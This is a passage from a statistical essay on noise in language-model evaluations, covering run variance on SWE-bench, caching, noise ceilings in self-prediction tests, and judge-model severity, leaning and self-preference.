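Lowering the temperature can also change the score. If the probabilities in Miller's example run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average score rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero, although the model is no more capable. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the researcher wants to study the model at that temperature. In a self-knowledge test, the temperature also affects the behaviour the model has to predict. At temperature zero, asking the model how often it would do something has little meaning, since the answer is nearly always "every time" or "never".

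### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest direct measurement of run noise cited here, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require an agent to fix a reported bug in real software. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the programs that let a model run commands and edit files) and two temperature settings, then ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

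The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the combination. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for calculation. The standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If it is 1.5, two runs of the same agent differ by up to 4.2 points 95% of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise.

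At temperature zero, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in three of the six combinations. None was lower than at the model's recommended temperature. This is strong evidence that scores still vary between runs at temperature zero, but only weak evidence that they vary more than at the recommended temperatures. A standard deviation of 1.5 from ten runs has a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 2.7, so even the largest proportional increase, from 0.7 to 1.2, could be chance.

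Changing the temperature sometimes changed the average score much more than the noise between runs. With the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Choosing zero for stability would have lowered this agent's score by 11 points and left the noise about the same.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced the noise to early differences between attempts. Two attempts by DeepSWE-preview at the same task typically diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, another model, Qwen3-32B, produced 93 identical tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. It then searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other, and only the attempt with the wider search fixed the fault.

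Individual tasks were less stable than the overall scores. With the better of its two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on more than a third of them. The overall score stays fairly steady because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. This averaging doesn't help a researcher who needs to know whether the model succeeds on a particular task, as in a test of self-prediction.

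These figures come from coding tasks that take many steps, so they should not be applied directly to self-knowledge tests. A one-word answer leaves much less room for small differences to build up, but 500 tasks average out far more run noise than 40 do. The same build-up can occur wherever a model writes at length before it answers. The figures are most relevant when the behaviour to be predicted is a long agent task, such as deciding which tools to call.

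### Run noise in paired comparisons

Pairing removes the item difficulty that both conditions share. It can't remove run noise, because random variation in the model's answers under one prompt is independent of the variation under the other. Wang, who works at Meta, measured both run noise and item noise in comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. In paired comparisons, run noise (which the study calls "prediction noise") was usually larger than item noise ("data noise").

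On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. When Wang compared two versions of a model trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, the item part was only about a sixth of the run part. With one answer per task, the two versions differed by 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. After Wang averaged the results over five successive stages of training, they differed by 3.5 standard errors.

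HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, shows how pairing and averaging work together. The table gives Wang's approximate figures for two models that each solve about half the problems.

| Method of comparison | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
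| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that nearly all the variation on their programming problems was between problems. They measured the scores of single models, where differences in difficulty count in full. When the results of two similar models are paired, most of that variation cancels because the same problems tend to be hard for both.

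Wang also found a rule of thumb for paired comparisons with one answer per item: the standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The rule implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two sets of marks. The correlation in the invented example is only 0.18, so its paired standard error is 9.3 points, higher than the 7.5 the rule would give.

Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, and the study doesn't establish whether its findings hold for other kinds. There is some reason to expect large run noise when comparing two prompts for self-prediction, since both conditions use the same model and situations. But reflection might improve predictions for some situations and worsen them for others, which would add item noise that pairing doesn't remove. Finding out would require repeated runs of a self-knowledge test.

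### When the record is also a sample

A test of self-prediction checks a model's answers against a record of its own behaviour, and that behaviour can vary from run to run, just as the answers can. A mathematics problem, by contrast, has the same solution however often a model attempts it. If a model gave way to an insistent user in one conversation out of five, its true rate of giving way is still unknown.

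The benchmark of Zeng and colleagues has nine tasks of this kind. They took prompts from four existing collections, on school mathematics, programming, safety and social bias, and prepared small edits to them, such as adding a false hint or an extra instruction.

| Task | Question to the model | Record of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Decision | Will this edit change your answer? | Whether the majority answer changed |
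| Flip-Rate | How likely is this edit to change your answer? | Share of pairs of answers that differed |
| Output-Prediction | What will your full output be? | The actual output |
| Self-Accuracy | How likely are you to answer correctly? | Share of answers that were correct |
| Confidence-Recall | What confidence did you report earlier? | The confidence reported with the answer |
| Perturbation-Choice | Which of three edits is most likely to change your answer? | The edit that changed most answers |
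| Component-Attribution | Which part of the prompt affects your answer most? | The part whose removal changed most answers |
| Edit-Proposal | What edit would change your answer? | Whether the proposed edit changed it |
| Feature-Rate | How likely is a certain feature in your output? | Share of outputs with the feature |

In the Feature-Rate item described earlier, one of five programs had the feature, the forecast was 0.92 and the mark was 0.48. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 72%. If the true rate were one half, the model would produce at most one such program in five about 19% of the time, and the mark calculated from the true rate would be 1 − (0.92 − 0.50)², or 0.82. Across the whole interval, that mark ranges from 0.16 to 0.96. The forecast was almost certainly too high, since a true rate of 0.92 would hardly ever produce one in five, but five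 programs give very little information about how far off it was.

A noisy record also lowers the average mark. If f is the forecast, q the true rate and K the number of samples in the record, then

expected mark = 1 − (f − q)² − q(1 − q)/K.

The last term is a penalty no forecaster can avoid. When the true rate is one half, a perfect forecast scores 0.95 on average with five samples and 0.75 with one.

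In tasks with numerical answers, the dummy predictor always gives the mean of the recorded rates. It incurs the same penalty as the model, so the penalty cancels when Zeng and colleagues subtract the dummy's score. (A very small error remains because the dummy's mean comes from the same records.) The average skill score is therefore about right even with one sample, though it is noisier.

For questions with a fixed set of answers, the dummy always gives the most common one, and noise in the record doesn't cancel out. In one Flip-Decision item, Claude Opus 4.7 used a loop in two of five programs for the original prompt and in all five for the edited one. The majority had changed, so the model's forecast of no change scored zero. If the true rate for the original prompt was 40%, about a third of repeated records would show a majority with loops, and the same forecast would get full marks. In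 a Perturbation-Choice item, the model refused once in five attempts under one edit and never under the other two, so a single refusal in 15 replies made its choice of another edit wrong.

Zeng and colleagues set the dummy's score to zero on Output-Prediction and Edit-Proposal, so these two tasks have no real baseline. Their raw scores count entirely as skill and make up much of the aggregate. This makes the best aggregate, 0.147, harder to interpret as knowledge of individual items.

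For the comparison of 18 models, Zeng and colleagues drew 25 prompts from each collection and repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, each of which selected new prompts and edits. This is much better than a single run, because the spread of the five results reflects variation in the items, the forecasts and the records together. But a 95% interval from only five values should multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of 1.96. The weighting also adds noise, because each group of items that share an edit counts equally, whatever its size. In one run, a group of three programming items had the same weight as a group of 31 items on social bias.

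To limit costs, the comparison used one sample of behaviour per prompt, at a requested temperature of zero. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models ran at temperature 1 instead, because their providers force that setting when reasoning is on. For those models, each recorded rate is a single random draw of 0 or 1. The raw scores therefore mix models whose records are nearly repeatable with models whose records are very noisy.

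Zeng and colleagues varied the number of samples for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and the aggregate skill stayed within its original 95% interval. But that model's skill was −0.007. Noise in the record mainly hides skill that a model has, so a model with none is a poor test of whether the number of samples matters.

Repeating only the forecasts would not reveal any of this. Every new forecast would be marked against the same record, so an unlucky record would produce the same wrong mark each time. The researcher in the invented example has this problem too, because she marks both prompts against one record of what the model did. To measure the noise in that record, she would have to run the model through the 40 situations again.

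### The noise ceiling

Researchers often measure self-prediction by the correlation between predicted and recorded rates. Noise in the recorded rates limits that correlation to the noise ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect self-prediction would reach.

To derive it, write each recorded rate as the true rate plus an error, y = q + e, where the errors are unrelated to the true rates. A perfect prediction equals q. Its covariance with y is then the variance of q, because the error contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviations of q and y gives

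noise ceiling = √( variance of q / (variance of q + variance of e) ).

For a record with K samples per situation, the variance of e is the average of q(1 − q), divided by K. The ceiling rises with more samples and also depends on how much the true rates differ between situations. The following invented cases show both effects.

| Samples per situation | Ceiling if true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Ceiling if they are spread evenly from 10% to 30% |
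|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

A measured correlation of 0.25 would be poor in the middle column with five samples, but close to perfect in the right-hand column. Adding situations makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but doesn't raise the ceiling, so a researcher who sampled thousands of situations once each could report a precise figure that is misleadingly low.

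Blandfort and Pawar calculated a ceiling for each of their twelve models on each test using a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new records from estimated rates. They dropped combinations of model and test in which behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank the situations. Treating the recorded rates as the true rates in such a simulation makes the ceiling too high, especially with few samples, because recorded rates include error and are therefore more spread out. In the right-hand column with five samples, doing so would give a ceiling of about 0.76 instead of 0.31.

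Dividing a measured correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without noise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applies this correction to correlations between models' self-ratings of personality and human ratings of their behaviour. For verbosity, the correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.71 after correction for noise in both sets of ratings. But the correction adds no evidence, and the interval for this correlation still included zero. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14 even though the human ratings were more reliable than for any other trait, so noise in those ratings is not a good explanation for the lack of a positive correlation.

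### Repeats that are not repeats

Repeated runs measure run noise only if the model generates a new answer each time. Many services save money by caching, which means storing a reply and returning it when the same request arrives again. *Ask Which, Not How Good* used repeated scores from judge models, but the service that passed on the requests initially returned a stored copy for 99.8% of the repeats, and the measured run noise was zero. The author discovered the fault from the response identifiers saved with the results, which are labels that a service attaches to each reply.

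A variance of exactly zero is therefore a reason to check for a cache. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) argues that the variation it found between repeated judgments must be real, because a full cache would have reduced it to exactly zero. Identical answers are less suspicious when they are single letters or numbers, which a stable model can easily repeat. Long free-text answers that match word for word at a normal temperature almost certainly come from a cache.

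If the researcher's second run had gone through such a service, all 40 replies would have been copies of those from the first run. She would have estimated a run variance of zero, attributed the whole band of ±18 points to her choice of situations, and wrongly concluded that further runs would waste money.

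## One judge model

The researcher in the invented example could repeat the runs to get new forecasts, but the same judge model would score all of them. A different judge might have given scores other than 65% and 75%, with a different gap between them.

### Four kinds of judging error

A judge is inconsistent if it gives the same answer different marks on different occasions. It is severe if it marks everything lower than other judges do, and lenient if it marks everything higher. It leans towards a condition, meaning a particular prompt or model, if it favours that condition more than other judges do after allowing for its severity. Condition-by-judge variation is how much judges differ in these leanings. Judges can also share an error, such as accepting a forecast that contradicts the record.

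The table shows what reduces each kind of error. Human labels are marks from careful human readers.

| Error | Marking the same answers again | More items | More judges | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Averages it out | Averages it out | Averages it out | Not needed |
| Severity | No effect | No effect | Brings scores closer to the judges' average | Reveal its size, so researchers can subtract it |
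| Leaning | No effect | No effect | Averages it out if judges lean in different directions | Reveal it if they cover both conditions |
| Shared mistakes | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reveal them |

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times. Repeated scores for one question had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so a single score was uncertain by ±1.2 points. The competing answers differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points on average. Averaging over 40 questions would reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.2 points if the errors on different questions were independent.

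A judge's errors are sometimes not independent. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), Claude Opus graded the same slide decks twice. Scores for decks graded in the same session tended to shift together, and a single session accounted for most of the change in each average. The observed shifts suggest a margin of error of ±3.2 points for the average, compared with about ±1.9 if the errors were independent, but the ±3.2 estimate is based on only two repetitions.

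*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separated several of these errors. Twelve judges scored each of 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The standard deviation was about 43 points between a judge's repeated scores for the same essay, 64 for differences in severity between judges, and 59 for disagreements about particular essays. Averaging the repeated scores reduced only the first of these errors. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, yet all twelve correlated about equally with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), because adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's severity reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error varied from essay to essay, so no constant correction could remove it.

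Scores often vary far more between judge models than between repeated marks from the same judge. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored emotional-support conversations on 10-point scales. The standard deviation was 0.095 between repeated marks from one judge and 1.439 between judges, about 15 times as large. The ratio depends on the task and the judges. In Sunkavalli's data, the combined standard deviation from differences in judges' severity and in their scoring of particular essays was only about twice that of repeated marks.

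*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between severity and leaning. Five models each answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, and scored all five sets of answers from 1 to 10. The table covers two of the models.

| Judge | Score for Gemini 3 Flash | Score for Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 0.00 |
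| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.39 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 6.09 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 5.99 | 2.69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 7.16 | 2.72 |

If the judges differed only in severity, the five score differences in the last column would be equal, apart from noise. Claude and Gemini differ in severity by more than a point but give almost the same difference between the two models. Llama and Claude give Gemini similar scores, but their differences between the two models are more than two points apart.

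Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal mistakes they share. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that finding how often a judge is right, or in which direction it errs, requires answers whose correct marks are known. Adding more items without such marks doesn't help.

### Why more items can't remove a leaning

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand treats each mark as a sum of parts: an overall average, the quality of the condition, the difficulty of the item, the severity of the judge, and the ways in which these interact. The researcher compares two prompts on the same item with the same judge. When she subtracts one mark from the other, the item's difficulty and the judge's severity disappear because both marks contain them. So does any special harshness that the judge shows towards that item under both prompts. This leaves

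difference on one item = real difference + L + item-specific variation,

where L is how much more the judge leans towards one prompt than the other. The item-specific variation is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so it averages out over many items. But L is the same on every item, and its average over n items is (L + L + … + L)/n = L. A thousand items leave it exactly as large as ten do.

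Anand's formula for the error variance of one condition's score, when researchers compare conditions on shared items and judges, is

error variance = σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ),

with nᵢ items, nⱼ judges and nᵣ repeated marks. The letter s stands for "system", Anand's word for a condition.

| Term | Source of the variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ | Some conditions do better on some items | Items |
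| σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ | Some judges favour some conditions | Judges |
| σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) | A judge favours a condition on particular items | Items and judges |
| σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ) | A judge marks the same answer differently on another occasion | Items, judges and repeats |

Condition-by-judge variation is σ²ₛⱼ, and nothing divides it except the number of judges. A delta contains the errors of two conditions, so its variance is twice the error variance. With one judge and endless items, every other term vanishes and the noise band is

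0 ± 1.96 × √(2σ²ₛⱼ).

Anand calls the half-width of this band the minimum detectable difference, but the earlier quantity with that name is about 1.4 times as large.

The same term limits reliability, which is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between conditions. If σ²ₛ is the variance of the real scores, then

reliability = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + error variance).

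With one judge, adding items can raise reliability only as far as the single-judge ceiling, σ²ₛ/(σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ). A "real" score means the average over all the judges a researcher would have accepted, so it includes any mistakes those judges share.

### How high the ceiling is

Anand measured the ceiling by having nine judges mark each answer from 42 systems three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. The items came from MT-Bench and two similar sets of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. A fourth set, given to a slightly different group of systems, contained items chosen because systems' scores on them varied widely.

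Three of the nine judges were included to test the panel's limits: a deliberately weak model, an old model and a second copy of one judge from another provider. Anand therefore treats the other six, all current at the time of the study, as the main panel. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Item set | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 (0.44–0.71) | 0.798 (0.68–0.87) |
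| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 (0.55–0.80) | 0.829 (0.71–0.90) |
| Specially chosen items | 0.746 (0.66–0.81) | 0.929 (0.89–0.95) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 (0.69–0.86) | 0.918 (0.86–0.95) |

The conventional threshold for adequate reliability is 0.8. Three of the four sets reach it with the six current judges, but none do with all nine. A ceiling follows from the algebra, but its height depends on which judges researchers consider acceptable. Running the same model through a second provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement as switching to a different model, so the two copies are still nearly one judge.

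The usual error bars leave out σ²ₛⱼ. With 30 items, one of Anand's nine judges and one run, the half-width of the band was 0.58 to 1.24 points, depending on the item set. A bootstrap that resampled only the items gave 0.34 to 0.49 points, understating the half-width by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. The bands the researcher calculated from her 40 item differences also leave out σ²ₛⱼ.

### Better rubrics and direct comparisons

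Clearer marking instructions can raise the ceiling at no extra cost per mark. Anand first used a general rubric that asked only for an overall score from 0 to 5, then switched to MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a scale from 1 to 10 and supply reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. The ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same systems, items and judges. Huang and colleagues rewrote a rubric so that judges had to count specific features. This cut the standard deviation between strong judges by 85%, but a weak 7-billion-parameter judge hardly improved. In the researcher's benchmark, asking "Does the forecast name the action in the record?" would probably leave less room for bias than asking "How well does the forecast match?"

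Judges also agree more when they choose between two answers than when they score one at a time. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent on 24 items, using four judges. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. That difference is larger than the median gain of 7 points in the published comparisons Anand collected. This position bias varied by system and reached 25 points. Researchers can present every pair in both orders and average the results, which takes twice as many judgments.

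One judge may be unable to detect small differences even with a ceiling of 0.986. The 12 systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and their real win rates had a standard deviation of about 28 points. Anand estimated σ²ₛⱼ at 0.0011 after averaging the two orders. With that value, the formula for endless items gives a noise band of about ±9 points. One judge could therefore rank these systems reliably but still not establish a five-point difference between two of them.

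Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that the choice of judge can matter a great deal even in direct comparisons. Five current judges each compared 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers, seeing each pair in both orders. Human users had already voted on every pair. Han and Kim then ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts. The rank correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.89 for two judges, 0.67 for two others and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

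Giving Luna more items to judge helped little. For 16 of the 23 pairs of chatbots where humans had a clear preference, up to 100 of Luna's verdicts didn't reliably recover that preference. A judge's consistency also didn't show how well it agreed with humans. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict three times on 87% of the repeated items and Luna on 81%, a much smaller gap than the one between their rankings. However, each human vote is one user's preference, so a judge that disagrees with the votes isn't necessarily wrong.

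A second judge helped only in some cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs of chatbots. Requiring both to agree left the count at 22, because they were wrong about the same pair. Requiring another judge, Luna, to agree with either of them removed most of Luna's wrong conclusions but left only eight pairs with a conclusion.

### The band in the invented example

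Suppose judges' leanings have a standard deviation of 4 points per condition in the researcher's benchmark. This number is invented, and she couldn't estimate it from a single judge's marks. Leanings would then add 4² + 4² = 32 to the variance of the delta. However many situations she wrote, the band would be at least 1.96 × √32, or about ±11 points, and her measured delta of 10 would lie inside it.

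With a finite number of items, the variance from the items adds to the variance from the judges' leanings. The next table assumes that the item-by-item differences still have the measured standard deviation of 59 points and that the judges' leanings are independent.

| Items | Band from items alone | Band with one judge's leaning | Band with the average leaning of four judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±18 | ±21 | ±19 |
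| 160 | ±9 | ±14 | ±11 |
| 1,000 | ±4 | ±12 | ±7 |
| Endless | 0 | ±11 | ±6 |

With 40 items, the small number of items is still the larger problem. With 1,000, a paper that calculated its margin of error in the usual way would report ±4 points when the correct figure was ±12.

The ceiling for her benchmark would depend on the conditions she compared. If their real scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the ceiling would be 400/(400 + 16), or 0.96. For conditions as similar as two prompts for one model, the standard deviation might be 4 points and the ceiling 0.50. The band would be ±11 points in both cases, so it is more useful for judging a single difference between scores.

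### Do a fixed judge's errors cancel?

Many researchers defend the use of one judge by arguing that its errors cancel in a comparison. The argument has three premises:

1. The same judge marks both conditions in the same way.
2. Its errors therefore add the same amount to both scores.
3. Subtracting one score from the other removes any amount that both contain.

It follows that the delta contains no judging error, even if both scores do.

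Keeping the judge the same takes some care because companies update their models. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with version 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. If the researcher marked the plain forecasts before such an update and the reflective ones after it, her delta would include the change in the judge's severity. She can avoid this by fixing the version and marking both sets together in mixed order, which also protects against shifts between sessions.

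The weak step is the inference from the same judge to the same error. With right-or-wrong marks, it fails even when the judge treats both prompts identically. Let p be the share of forecasts that are really right, m the share of right forecasts that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong forecasts that it accepts. Then

measured score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the judge rejects a share m of right forecasts and accepts a share f of wrong ones, and these rates are the same for both prompts, the measured difference is (1 − m − f) times the real one. With m at 10% and f at 20%, a real difference of 10 points would be measured as 7. These errors shrink a real difference but can't create one where none exists.

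A judge can create a score difference between two prompts if its error rate is different for each. The reflection prompt tends to produce hedged prose. Asked about a refund that the rules forbid, the model might write with the plain prompt, "I would refuse." After reflecting, it might write, "I would probably refuse, although I might offer a partial refund if the customer seemed distressed." If the model then offers a partial refund, the judge may well accept the second forecast because it mentions that outcome, even though it called a refusal more likely. The judge may also be more likely to accept a forecast simply because the writing is careful and thoughtful.

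Suppose human reviewers found that the model had forecast 24 of the 40 situations correctly with each prompt. If the judge accepted all of these, plus two of the 16 wrong plain forecasts and six of the 16 wrong reflective ones, the scores would be 26 and 30. The entire 10-point difference would then come from the four extra wrong forecasts accepted with the reflective prompt. Repeating the marking would reproduce most of the judge's errors, and adding situations would produce more errors of the same kind. Human labels for the forecasts from both prompts would reveal the problem, as long as the rubric included a rule for marking forecasts that name two actions.

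*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) compares memory systems for AI assistants, with one model writing all the answers and one judge marking them "so that shared error cancels in differential claims". Spencer adds that an error related to the style of the answers isn't shared, because different systems lead to different styles. To check how much this mattered, Spencer had a judge from another model family mark all the answers again.

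The main finding, that one memory system did better with three weeks of history and another with nine, held under the second judge, and the reversal grew from 17.3 to 24.1 points. A smaller result was no longer significant. On the short histories, the best system led the runner-up by 22 correct answers out of 825 under the first judge (p = 0.010) and by 19 under the second (p = 0.15). The lead hardly shrank, but the number of questions that only one of the two systems answered correctly rose from 68 to 157, which made the comparison much noisier.

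Another of Spencer's results depended almost entirely on the judge. Under the first judge, the best system gave a confident wrong answer to 12.8% of the questions on the longer histories, and a rival to 17.0%. Under the stricter second judge, the rates for all four memory systems rose to about 23% to 24%, which removed most of the gap.

*User as Code* (2026), another study of assistants' memory, offers a more favourable case. Claude Opus 4.7 re-marked every answer that Gemini 3 Flash had marked. On one test it scored every system 2 to 6 points lower, and the ranking stayed the same. Most of the difference in severity therefore cancelled out when the systems were compared. But if one system loses two points and another loses six, the gap between them changes by four, which matters when the gap is only a few points.

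These results support the argument that the judge's errors cancel out in a comparison if the score difference is large and the answers are similar in style. There is little support for it when the difference is small and the comparison is between a plain prompt and one that changes how the model writes.

Rotating several judges among the items can reduce leaning without extra marks. Zhu and colleagues tested this with five marks per question. When one randomly chosen judge gave all five, the top model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time, compared with 20% when the judges rotated. In a comparison of two prompts, the same judge should mark both forecasts for each situation so that severity still cancels. Rotation brings the result closer to the panel's average, which still includes any leaning that all the judges share.

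### Judges that mark their own family

One much-studied kind of leaning is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Measuring it requires some care, because a judge that scores itself highly may be lenient in general or may really have given the best answers. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, corrects for both:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − its average score for others) − (the same gap according to the other judges).

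GPT-5.6 Sol's result was 0.83 points, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. The model was the strictest judge on the panel, but it judged itself noticeably less strictly.

Judges can also favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports an average preference of 0.067 for a judge's own model family, where zero means no preference. The estimate was positive in all 72 versions of the analysis but fell to 0.037 without the Qwen judge. In Han and Kim's study, three of the five judges favoured chatbots from their own company, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its own company's down, and GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's over those of its own maker, OpenAI. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee neutrality.

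Much of what looks like self-preference may be ordinary difficulty in judging. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Earlier studies had counted a judge's vote for its own answer as bias whenever that answer was wrong or worse than a rival's. To separate bias from difficulty, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how often the judge voted for it. They counted only the excess votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

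On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time. It favoured other models' wrong answers even more often, by 7.6 points, so no self-preference remained. For Qwen 2.5 32B on open-ended requests, the measured preference fell from 22.3% to 11.9% but stayed statistically significant. Across the experiments, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost significance. Most of the judges tested were older and fairly small, so the proportion may differ for current models.

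The same explanation could apply to Zhu and colleagues' Qwen judge, which ranked itself joint first although the panel ranked it last. It scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, so it barely distinguished them.

Anand estimated that self-preference explained only 0.8% to 4.8% of condition-by-judge variation, so excluding related judges would leave most of that variation in place. Self-preference matters even less in the researcher's example, because one model wrote both sets of forecasts and a preference for that model's family would help both prompts about equally. It would matter more if she compared the self-knowledge of two different models. Her judge also has an easier task than one marking mathematics, because it only needs to compare the forecast with the record. The comparison becomes harder when the record is long or the forecast is vague.

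### Rules and judges in one benchmark

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) combines rules and judges to test how well 35 models monitor and revise their own reasoning. A model first analyses a problem, such as a medical diagnosis, and gives its confidence in five claims. It then revises its analysis using a checklist, which includes, for example, identifying the claim it is least sure of. Finally, it receives eight other models' analyses and revises its own again. Of the 130 problems, 100 have no single correct answer, so the benchmark mostly measures whether a model revises its views in proportion to the evidence.

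The overall score has three equally weighted parts, which rely on judges to different degrees. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models.

| Part | Method of scoring | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective updating | Rules only | 57.2 | 53.7 |
| Social robustness | 85% rules, the rest judges | 58.6 | 57.2 |
| Epistemic articulation | Judges plus computed measures of the text | 66.8 | 70.6 |
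| Overall | All three parts | 59.6 | 58.7 |

GPT-5.4, the newer model, scored lower than GPT-4.1 on the scores calculated by rules and higher on the judges' marks for writing. Abtahi and colleagues also calculated a second overall score entirely from the judges' marks, which reverses the models' order, with GPT-5.4 fifth out of 35 and GPT-4.1 eleventh. They suggest that later models may have become more polished without getting better at monitoring themselves, but acknowledge that judges may systematically prefer the way language models write. The scores fit either explanation, or both, and the differences of three to four points could also be partly noise.

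To limit judge bias, the benchmark takes each judged score as the median from three judges of different families, none of them from the family of the model being scored. The median reduces the influence of one unusual judge but can't correct a bias toward polished prose that all three share. Excluding related judges also means that models from different families may be scored by different panels, and then differences in the judges' strictness no longer cancel out when the models are compared. This doesn't affect the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, because they belong to the same family and the same judges are available for both.

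The rules aren't fully independent of language models either. For problems without a correct answer, they compare a model's confidence with the majority view of 28 other models. Three judges, one of them GPT-4.1, also checked whether each majority view was right, and their verdicts reversed the direction of scoring for 43 of the 650 claims. Errors by the models that supplied the answer key can therefore lead to wrong scores.

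## One model under test

Suppose the researcher in the invented example had thousands of situations, dozens of runs and a faultless judge, and the reflection prompt still scored 10 points higher. She would know a great deal about the one model she tested, but not whether reflection helps other language models.

### What one backend can support

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can one backend supply it? |
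|---|---|---|
| Some model can do this | One clear success that isn't due to chance or a fault in the test | Yes |
| This model does it, and this often | Enough items and runs on that model | Yes, for that version and those settings |
| Language models in general do it | A varied set of models, with differences between them counted as error | No |
| Greater size or a kind of training causes it | Models that differ in size or training and in little else | Only if researchers retrain it themselves |

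Testing one model can also refute a claim about all models, since a single exception is enough. But a model's failure on a test counts as an exception only if the test would detect the ability in a model that has it.

Researchers can present a result from one model as a finding about models in general. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions. They recorded the probabilities it gave to each action immediately and after reasoning at length, and its forecast of what it would say after reasoning. The forecasts were closer to the reasoned answers than the immediate answers were. They write that this "definitively shows that models latently have access to long-term policy behavior", but the comparison they plot comes from GPT-5.2 alone.

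### Models as a fixed or a random factor

Statisticians treat a factor as fixed if the conclusion covers only the cases tested, and as random if those cases stand for a larger population. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark objected that studies of language commonly tested a sample of people on a sample of words, but their statistics allowed only for the variation between people. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the result might hold for any group of readers but not for other nouns and verbs.

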